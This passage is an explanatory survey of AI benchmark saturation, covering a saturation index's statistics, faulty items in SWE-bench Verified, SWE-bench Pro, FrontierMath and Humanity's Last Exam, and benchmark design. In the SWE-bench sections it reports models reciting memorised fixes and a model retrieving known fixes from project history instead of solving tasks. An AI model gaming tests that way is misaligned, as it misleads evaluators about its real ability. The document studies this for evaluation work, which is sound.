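| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | less than 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | less than 0.001 |

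Three of these four benchmarks have high or very high saturation when the index uses √n, but only LiveBench does, and only just, when it uses n. GPQA Diamond also changes category. The five best scores that Akhtar and colleagues recorded for it range from 82.9% to 87.7%. Their table lists 564 questions, but the Diamond subset has 198. With 198, the index is 0.88 using √n and 0.16 using n.

Akhtar and colleagues ran a version of this check on all 60 benchmarks. When they switched from √n to n, only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore much better evidence about which benchmarks have the most tightly clustered top scores than about how many are saturated.

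Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest tests to get tiny standard errors. But a test with 100,000 items does have very little sampling error. The remaining error comes from other sources. For instance, leaderboards may give the same model different instructions or use different programs to grade its answers. Adding items doesn't remove these errors, so it would make more sense to measure them and add them to the standard error than to treat the test as smaller than it is.

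Using n in the same formula would not give a sensible count either. If five equally able models answered independently, luck alone would typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. The index would be about 0.07, so the benchmark would count as having low saturation even though the models did not differ in ability. The cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 only make sense with the inflated standard errors.

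They also conflict with the paper's own rule for statistical similarity. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as similar if the gap between them is no more than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or higher. Even many benchmarks in the "low" band meet that rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart and the index is 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues say this benchmark retains "strong discriminative power". That description is reasonable, since the gap is nearly nine standard errors by the usual formula, but by the paper's formula the gap is only 1.2 standard errors.

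Results for individual items would help more than a different power of n. Two models on the same leaderboard usually answer the same questions, so many of their mistakes overlap. In the example with 1,000 items, the first model makes 50 mistakes and the fifth makes 70. If 40 of the items they fail are the same, the first model fails 10 items that the fifth gets right, and the fifth fails 30 that the first gets right. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of those 40 items, and the difference between their wins would have a standard error of 6.3. The actual difference of 20 is about 3.2 standard errors, which is convincing evidence that the first model is better at these questions. Comparing only the two percentages gives 1.88 standard errors. Leaderboards rarely publish item-by-item answers, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend this sort of analysis for future work.

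### Stuck or finished?

The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of the highest possible score on each benchmark, so they used the best score any model had achieved. The best models are always close to a ceiling defined this way, so in practice the index measures only whether the leading scores cluster.

LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500 (0.99 versus 0.92), even though the top models score about 79% on LiveBench and 98% to 99% on MATH-500. The paper describes LiveBench as probably stagnant. The formula favours this ordering because, for the same lead, it gives a higher index to scores nearer 50%, where the standard error is larger. On a test of 1,000 items, a two-point lead gives an index of 0.97 when the scores are 52% and 50%, but 0.89 when they are 95% and 93%.

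The count of 29 therefore mixes benchmarks that models have nearly completed, such as MATH-500, with others on which the leading models currently have similar scores, such as LiveBench. Testers need harder problems to rank models on MATH-500, but LiveBench may become useful again without any change when somebody builds a better model.

It helps to look at the top score alongside the index, as Majumdar (2026) does in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* for benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. All the mathematics benchmarks with a high index had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, although all but one had a high index. Two older question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had a high index without near-perfect top scores.

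Majumdar explains the difference by how much of the right answer a model can work out from its instructions. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, but a request for a moving short story doesn't, because readers disagree about what is moving. He defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as the share of the uncertainty about the target output that the input resolves, and proves that no model can exceed this ceiling, however large it is. More context can raise the ceiling. Asking for a story in the style of an author the user likes gives the model more information, but some disagreement about taste will remain.

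If this is right, some benchmarks with top scores of perhaps 80% already have little room left to measure progress, because no model could score much higher. But the pattern could also arise because graders of writing are inconsistent, current models share a weakness, or developers have put less effort into fiction than into mathematics. Majumdar's proof shows that a ceiling must exist wherever the input leaves the answer open, but not that the scores on these leaderboards have reached it.

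### Secrecy, size and age

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. They found no sign that private benchmarks were less saturated than public ones, even though models can't memorise answers that nobody has published. The conference slides list private test sets among the "myths" about what prevents saturation.

That conclusion is too strong for this sample, which had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Suppose half of all public benchmarks are highly saturated and secrecy cuts the proportion to a quarter. There would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, and secrecy would then appear to make no difference. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps, because there is a 6% chance of that result when half of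 all private benchmarks are highly saturated.

Secrecy can stop models from memorising the answers, but it probably offers limited protection because they can still get better at the task. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months even though most of its problems were private.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer choices and 31 that ask for a free response, and no significant difference between 14 benchmarks that generate questions from templates and 46 that don't. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. They state in the abstract that expert curation makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation, but they list their comparison of curation methods among those that differences in age may distort.

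In a statistical model that included many features together, the number of items and the age of the benchmark were the most consistent predictors of the index. Larger tests had lower values, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. With scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.97 for a 100-item test and 0.70 for a 10,000-item test, even though the models and the difficulty are the same. More items do make it easier to separate two models that are close together, as the Rasch example showed. But the finding is not independent evidence that large benchmarks last longer.

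The evidence on age is weaker than the abstract suggests. Older benchmarks had a higher average index, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age became a consistent predictor only after Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for other features, so its importance depends on which features they included and how well 60 benchmarks can separate their effects. Leaderboards may also contribute to the trend. If developers stop submitting new models to an old benchmark, its top five models will be from a similar generation, and their scores may cluster for that reason alone.

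Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure, as developers keep tuning their models to a test that doesn't change. A simpler possibility is that models improved while the test stayed the same. A snapshot of 60 leaderboards can't show which explanation is right, or how fast any benchmark became saturated, since measuring speed requires scores from several dates.

### Scores over time

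An earlier survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), did follow scores over time. It collected results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from the website Papers With Code and traced each benchmark's record score, which rises whenever a new system beats the previous best. It kept the 1,079 curves, from 654 benchmarks, that had at least five records over at least a year, and used a program to sort them by shape.

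The largest group, 460 curves, grew fairly continuously. Another 378, about 35% of the total, fitted a pattern of saturation or stagnation, rising early and then flattening. The other 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump. In the 2026 study, 48% of benchmarks had a high index, but the two percentages do not show that saturation became more common. Ott and colleagues counted curves, sometimes several for one benchmark, and their 654 benchmarks dated from before ChatGPT and covered computer vision as well as language. Akhtar and colleagues studied a much smaller group of prominent language benchmarks at a single point in each one's history.

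It is also hard to tell from either survey whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling. Ott and colleagues scaled each curve between its lowest and highest recorded scores, so a curve that flattened at 60% would look the same as one that flattened at 99%. They point out that a flat curve may mean models have reached the limit of the test, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. Loss of interest was a real possibility for many of the tests, since only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

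Ott and colleagues' data, which came from Papers With Code, was also incomplete. From a random sample of papers, they estimated that it included only about a third of record-setting results. The missing results could make a steady rise look like a sudden jump, or hide later progress on a benchmark where scores seemed to have stopped rising.

Even so, the 241 late jumps are a reason not to retire a benchmark just because its scores have been flat for a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI described a more recent jump on GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of information in a very long text. Earlier models had scored less than 40%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%.

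## Does a near-perfect score show mastery or a faulty test?

Scores that flatten out or approach 100% may reflect real ability, leaked test items, models tuned to the test's format, or faults in the test. An incorrect answer key holds scores down by marking correct answers wrong, while lenient marking raises them by accepting wrong answers.

Researchers can look for the cause of a near-perfect score in three main ways: writing new items of the same kind, auditing the existing items, or reading transcripts of what the model did during the test.

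| Possible cause | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Mastery | Scores hold up on fresh items, and transcripts show the model working out its answers |
| Leaked items | Scores drop on fresh items, and the model can recite old ones |
| Tuning to the format | Scores hold up on fresh items in the same format but drop in a new one |
| Wrong answer key | An audit finds correct answers that the test marks wrong |
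| Lenient marking | An audit finds wrong answers that the test marks right |

### Fresh items for an old test

GSM8K, the set of school word problems, has had an unusually careful check of the first kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style that people wrote without help from language models.

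Scores could drop simply because the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

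Other models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. So although GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's practice set, leakage probably explains little of its high score. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, which it can't have memorised.

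Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the exact text of GSM8K's test problems. Scores tended to drop further for models that were more likely to do so, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops was relatively unlikely to reproduce the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or selected the version that did best on GSM8K. The Llemma models' training data contained a few of the actual problems, yet their scores showed almost no drop, so finding test items in the training data doesn't establish that they raised the score.

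### From a bug report to a test item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. It has 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item starts with a bug report or request on GitHub, the website where the project's developers share their code. The developers had already resolved it with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that usually comes with small programs, called tests, that check whether the change works.

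According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the item only if its code passes both kinds of test.

This method produces realistic items with little effort, but the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. In one item, a user of the library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". The developers decided to leave the setting ignored and warn users that it would be removed later. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, though the user's report never mentions a warning. A model fails the item if it makes the setting work, as the user seemed to want.

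In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 items from SWE-bench, with three reviewing each item. OpenAI dropped any item in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the items, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original test and 33.2% of Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy items, but average scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible ones.

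### A ceiling at 83.6%

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items, even though all 138 had passed the 2024 check.

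The most common fault was a test that required an unstated detail. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", but the bug report doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check work beyond the described task. A mathematics item describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

These figures give a rough *noise ceiling*, the highest score a perfect test-taker could expect from a test with faulty items. The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 items it examined (59.4%). If nobody could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The 362 items outside the audit can reasonably count as passable because o3 solved them consistently. The best score was less than three points below this ceiling, so the slowdown looked like a fault of the test.

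Models then scored above the ceiling. R&D World (2026) compiled figures from Anthropic's own reports, which give Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the independent evaluator Vals AI also got 95.0% for Fable 5, so that result doesn't depend on Anthropic's set-up. Mythos 5's score means it passed about 478 of the 500 items. Even if it passed all 418 sound ones, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

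### How a model can pass a faulty item

A faulty item can still be solvable. OpenAI describes the 82 faulty items as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model that studies the surrounding code may guess what the developers called their function. Guessing well takes some skill, but not quite the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

A model may also have memorized the fix. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that looked almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, and chose to include it.

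OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item, with up to 15 rounds to draw out what they remembered. All three could recite details of some items or their fixes, and Gemini reproduced one fix after seeing only the item's ID. This is strong evidence of leakage, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 items each model could recite, so we can't tell how many points the leakage added.

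OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement at real software work. That conclusion goes further than OpenAI's evidence, because models have also improved a great deal on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found much less leakage.

Some models look up the answer. Software projects keep a history of changes, so a careless tester may leave the later fix on the same computer as the problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test that deletes the later changes and blocks internet access.

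The audit may also have overcounted errors. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the items contained errors. That would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, only just below Mythos 5's score.

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. OpenAI picked items that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. But models tend to pass tests that accept incomplete work, so those items are unlikely to end up in such a sample. The number of lenient items in Verified is therefore unknown.

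Testing a model on bug reports written after its training ended would help separate guessing from memory. A model that guesses well should score about the same on new reports that are equally vague. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that collects new items from GitHub, and its first benchmark drew 294 of them from 169 projects. It also warns that developers often tune the software around their models on parts of SWE-bench, which could raise scores without any leak. However, new items can still have faulty tests if the tests come from pull requests.

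### SWE-bench Pro repeats the fault

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. The center says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the newer test gives a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix several weaknesses of older tests. They left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average fix is 107 lines across four files. To discourage leakage into training data, they used code whose licence makes it legally awkward for companies to train on, along with private code bought from start-ups. They keep 858 of the 1,865 items secret so they can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the 731 public ones.

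SWE-Bench Pro still took its hidden tests from the projects' own code changes. Such tests can fail correct work, so Deng and colleagues added written requirements and, where necessary, the names the tests expected. In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items with these additions and 8.4% without them.

They didn't solve the problem, though. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random items. The most common fault was lenient tests. One item requires a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another item, the tests preserve a bug that the developers later fixed, so a correct solution fails.

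In July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate human review, five engineers reviewed each item, and the total judged broken was 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

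Mythos 5, the best model at the time, had scored 80.3%, which is higher than the 70% that seems to be the maximum possible score if 30% of the items are broken.

Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes lenient items, which are easier to pass than they should be. The engineers most often chose leniency as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Those items shouldn't lower the ceiling:

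| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Other broken items | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Fewest of those that a score of 80.3% must include | 26 | 36 |

This is approximate, since the engineers often found several faults in one item. Most of the gap between 70% and 80.3% disappears, and Mythos 5 could have made up the rest by guessing or remembering a few dozen fixes. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who claimed to have audited all of Pro, considered 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. If 15% is correct, a model could score up to 85% by solving only the solvable items, and Mythos 5 could have reached 80.3% without guessing or remembering any fixes.

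Later scores are harder to explain. Morph, a software vendor, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, based on a collection of developers' self-reported results. If that figure is accurate, Opus 5.5 passed more than half of the items that OpenAI's reviewers considered broken for reasons other than leniency.

OpenAI also says that the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This exaggerates the improvement, because the 23.3% comes from a run of GPT-5 at its medium setting with a $2 cost limit. In the main results reported by Deng and colleagues, which had no such limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. From that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

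### Reading the transcripts

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built an AI agent to read transcripts and check how models were getting their answers on Pro. The agent found that in 63% of the items Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its "Max" setting, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% (Hyrax, 2026).

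If both figures describe the same run, the 63% of successes in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix account for about 55 of its original 87 points. Yet the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those items itself and had looked up the fixes because that easier option was available. A transcript of a model copying an answer is good evidence that the test was insecure, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

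The restricted score of 73.0% is also below both ceilings in the table. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8, 69.2%, is much closer to 73.0% than to 87.1%. If Anthropic tested Mythos 5 the same way, lookup probably contributed little to that model's 80.3%.

### Auditors with something to sell

OpenAI sells coding models, and its audit undermined a test on which it was losing. R&D World lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on Pro, nearly 22 points behind Mythos 5. Cursor also sells a model that competes with Claude.

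These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, and some exists. The LessWrong audit came more than four months before OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after catching models copying fixes from the project history. OpenAI also published evidence against its own GPT-5.2, and Hyrax says that the score of Cursor's model fell about as much as Opus 4.8's when Cursor blocked the lookups.

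Pro almost certainly has serious faults. The exact share of broken items is less certain, because even OpenAI's two reviews differ by 49.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, even though mathematics problems with a single correct answer should be easier to mark than software. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

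If all those errors had caused the test to mark correct answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. A wrong mathematical answer is also much harder to guess than a function name. A model can match one only by making the same mistake as the problem's author or by having seen the answer key.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that every model's score rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed mostly the same. That makes sense if the errors affected all models about equally. A test with many errors in its answer key can still put models in roughly the right order, but it is a poor measure of how much they have left to learn.

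GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath set. This is some evidence that the corrections were right, because Astra is unlikely to match a wrong answer by chance. But OpenAI, which makes Astra, paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Correcting the answers doesn't rule out leakage, so it would be useful to compare Astra's results on the problems OpenAI can see with its results on the rest.

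### Repair, replace or retire

Epoch AI's response suited the fault it had found. The problems were still worth asking, so it corrected the answers where it could.

Replacing Verified with Pro didn't work as well because Pro was built in basically the same way. For both benchmarks, the designers judged every possible fix using tests that developers had written to check their own. Making the items harder probably made this worse, because a 107-line change across four files involves many more choices than a two-line change, and a hidden test can depend on any of them. The audits found faults other than leniency in at least 16% of Verified and about 24% of Pro, although they selected items differently.

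Morph reports that on 22 September 2026 Scale AI released a checked version of Pro with 642 public items. That is 89 fewer than in the previous version, where OpenAI's reviewers had found at least 200 broken items. Unless Scale AI repaired many of the others, or OpenAI's reviewers were too strict, the new version still contains many faulty items. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write items specifically for testing models.

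By contrast, the leading models did about as well on fresh problems as on the old ones in GSM8K, so their high scores were mostly genuine. These models can solve school word problems, and researchers who want to compare them should stop using GSM8K to do so.

A high score on Verified also seems to reflect mastery, though to a more limited extent. Reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of its 500 items and more than an hour for only 45. Leakage makes a score of 95% unreliable as an exact figure, but Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% on Pro's longer tasks with lookups blocked, so the best models can very likely fix ordinary bugs in Python projects.

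## How can a benchmark be designed to last longer?

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to outlast older coding tests, but OpenAI stopped recommending it ten months after its release. Designers can also prolong a test's life by starting with questions that every current model fails, replacing questions as they age, or setting tasks so long or so open-ended that no model is close to finishing them. All of these methods cost money or make the test less precise, and some make it harder without improving it.

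### Keeping only what models get wrong

The most direct method is to try each question on the best current models and discard it if they answer correctly. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) describes how the designers of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, used a version of this method called *adversarial filtering*. They had OpenAI's original GPT model write false endings for passages from video descriptions and how-to articles. A filter then picked endings that looked plausible to a language model but should strike people as nonsense, and human checkers reviewed the results. People chose the right ending about 95% of the time, while the best models of the day did so less than half the time.

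For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) filtered whole questions. They wanted it to be the last broad academic test with short, checkable answers that anyone would need. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than 100 subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

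Before submitting a question, a contributor tried it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and in a second round the organisers and selected reviewers chose the best questions. The top 50 questions won $5,000 each, the next 500 won $500 each, and everyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

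The finished version of Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, plus a private set for checking whether models are too closely fitted to the public ones. When the test was released in January 2025, o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which can't read images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues thought a model could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. On 1 May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on the full set with 46.4%, according to Scale AI figures reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

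The test has lasted fairly well. Its best full-set score rose by 2.3 logits in about 15 months, compared with 6.7 logits in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4.

The organisers also ask the model how confident it is in each answer, which gives them a second measurement per question. At release, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was over 70 percentage points for every model. In May 2026 it was 51 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The two models' accuracy differed by two points, about 1.5 standard errors, so this gap distinguished them more clearly than their accuracy did.

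### Why bad questions get through

A filter that keeps the questions models fail will also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If models fail 15% of the sound questions and all the faulty ones, about 193 questions get through, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 26%. These numbers are invented, but the 19% of questions that get through is close to the share for Humanity's Last Exam, where 13,000 out of 70,000 did.

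Human reviewers are supposed to catch faulty questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, however, they didn't have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would because the questions were so hard.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own agents and independent experts to check the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

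The organisers ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers per question and letting the question writers defend their answers. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, so much of the gap between the two audits probably comes from how they counted disputes. For the whole public set, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on a sample of 200 questions, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

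If every one of those disputes meant a wrong answer key, the noise ceiling would be about 85%. The real ceiling is probably higher, since experts can wrongly dispute a correct answer. Even 85% was far above the best score in May 2026, so the faults hadn't yet stopped the test from measuring progress. They will matter more as models approach the ceiling. Wei's *Successful language model evals* describes this happening with an older test, Natural Questions, where once GPT-4 arrived, a wrong answer from the model was more likely to mean that the key was wrong. In September 2026 the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

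The filter also rewards trick questions. In the forum comment *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus gives the example of a question that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted a fraction of a second. A chemist who answered "radon" would not show much ignorance. A model that learns to answer such questions may have learned mainly what their writers like to ask.

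### How much of a low score is bad luck?

A filtered test can also exaggerate later progress. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 imagines a designer who tries a model on a pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on the new test. If errors were purely random, another model of the same ability would score 70%, and people would credit it with an enormous improvement.

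Errors are never purely random, so a milder case is more realistic. Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions, never solves 100, and has an even chance on each of the other 400. On one attempt it fails about 300, and the designer keeps only those for the new test. When the same model tries them again, it solves about 100, so its score rises from 0% to 33% even though the model hasn't changed. If the designer instead keeps only questions that the model fails four times in a row, about 125 remain, and the model scores about 10% on a fifth attempt.

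Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions with several models, which works somewhat like repeated attempts, and its first results suggest that luck played a small part. GPT-4o, which was used in the filtering, scored 2.7% on the finished test. Grok 2, an xAI model that was not, scored 3.0%. If GPT-4o had failed mostly through bad luck, Grok 2 should have done much better. The rise to 46.4% is therefore mostly a real gain on these questions, whatever their quality.

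### Starting near zero

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) summarises the advice of Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, who recommends making new benchmarks extremely hard. He considers a test obsolete at launch if the best model already scores 80% on it, and says scores on a good one should start between 0.1% and 10%. He also suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning a test so hard that models could improve a great deal and still score zero.

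A lower starting score extends a benchmark's life at the beginning, when nearly every answer is a predictable failure and so gives very little information. Starting at 1% instead of 10% adds 2.4 logits to the distance models have to cover. That would take them about 16 months at the rate scores rose on Humanity's Last Exam, and five months at the rate on FrontierMath Tier 4. During those months, the test can show that models are bad at something, but it can hardly show which model is better. A score of exactly zero is even less informative, because the tasks may be broken.

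shash42 thinks designers should ask a different question: how high could a model score if its developers trained it specifically for this test, and what would it still be unable to do? Designers can find out before release by training a small model on similar questions, or by asking a coding agent to look for exploits. In one such experiment, shash42 and colleagues found that it was possible to answer at least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, without seeing the images. A low score on the day of release would not have revealed that weakness.

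GPQA used this kind of check to remove problematic questions and also had experts test one another's work. The benchmark stayed useful for about two years. This is only one case, and GPQA was expensive to make, but it suggests that careful checking can keep a test useful for at least as long as extreme difficulty can.

Designers can also guard against obscure questions when searching for new ones. *AutoBencher* (2024) uses a language model to look for sets of questions that are difficult for existing models, rank models differently from older tests, and cover important subjects. For example, it would favor a set about the Second World War over one about a random day in history. The oganesson question would be difficult enough but probably not important enough. The model writes questions using relevant documents, which should make its answer keys more reliable than if it worked from memory.

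### Replacing the questions regularly

Testers can keep a benchmark hard by writing new questions as models improve. On Dynabench, a platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues described in 2021, people try to write examples that fool a current model, and other people check that the examples are fair. When a better model becomes available, the next round of examples has to fool that one. The platform can keep producing hard examples as long as people can still find mistakes, but filtering for examples that fool a model favors trick questions in every round.

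LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so that a tester can select only those published after a model's training data ends. This guards against the kind of leak that GPT-4's Codeforces results revealed. LiveBench applies the same idea to several subjects, with questions based on recent competitions, papers and news.

Fresh questions are scarce. Wei advises including at least 1,000 questions in a test, because scores on smaller tests fluctuate too much. If contests supply 50 suitable problems a month, a model whose training ended four months ago can be tested on only 200 new ones. At a score of 50%, the standard error is then 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 problems. The tester can wait for more problems, but by then developers will have trained new models on the older ones.

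New questions of the same difficulty also don't raise a test's ceiling. A student contest has new problems every year, but they are still written for students, and a model that has mastered them will solve next year's set too. LiveBench used fresh questions, yet Akhtar and colleagues still found its leading models tightly clustered in their survey. Refreshing a test addresses leaks, but it makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's. Keeping the questions secret takes less work, but the survey included too few private tests to establish whether secrecy slows saturation.

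The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have sensibly combined the two methods. They are keeping a second private set of questions, written by people who contributed after the first release. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions, so that researchers still have a usable test when models reach the ceiling of the original.

### Turning up the difficulty

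It might be better to use a kind of task that designers can make harder at will. Epoch AI attempted this with MirrorCode, a programming test it developed with METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. An AI system has to rebuild a program so that it behaves exactly like the original. It can read the program's manual and run the original, but it can't see the code. To make the task harder, the designers choose a bigger program. Software ranges from programs with perhaps ten lines of code to projects with tens of millions.

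Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, told Epoch AI's podcast that he had expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI. But when the podcast was recorded, before the benchmark's release, models had already mastered many of the early tasks. The hardest task they could definitely complete was rebuilding a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an engineer without AI several weeks, but he calls the guess extremely speculative. The models had not finished the largest programs, which have around 100,000 lines, though he thought they probably would if they could work for longer.

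His explanation is that the task specifies exactly what the program must do, so a system can compare its version with the original, fix any difference it finds, and repeat. A larger program means more rounds of the same work. MirrorCode's designers can therefore raise the difficulty a long way by choosing larger programs, but this adds only a kind of difficulty that AI agents turned out to handle well. It can't add other kinds, such as a vague request from a customer who keeps changing his mind.

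Chaining is a cheaper way to lengthen a task. The designer links several problems so that each answer feeds into the next, and marks only the final result. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a chain of 13 steps about 25% of the time. A test that looked almost finished has room again. But the room disappears quickly:

| Success on each step | Success on a 13-step chain | Chain length that brings success down to about 25% |
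|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 77% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 94% | 277 steps |

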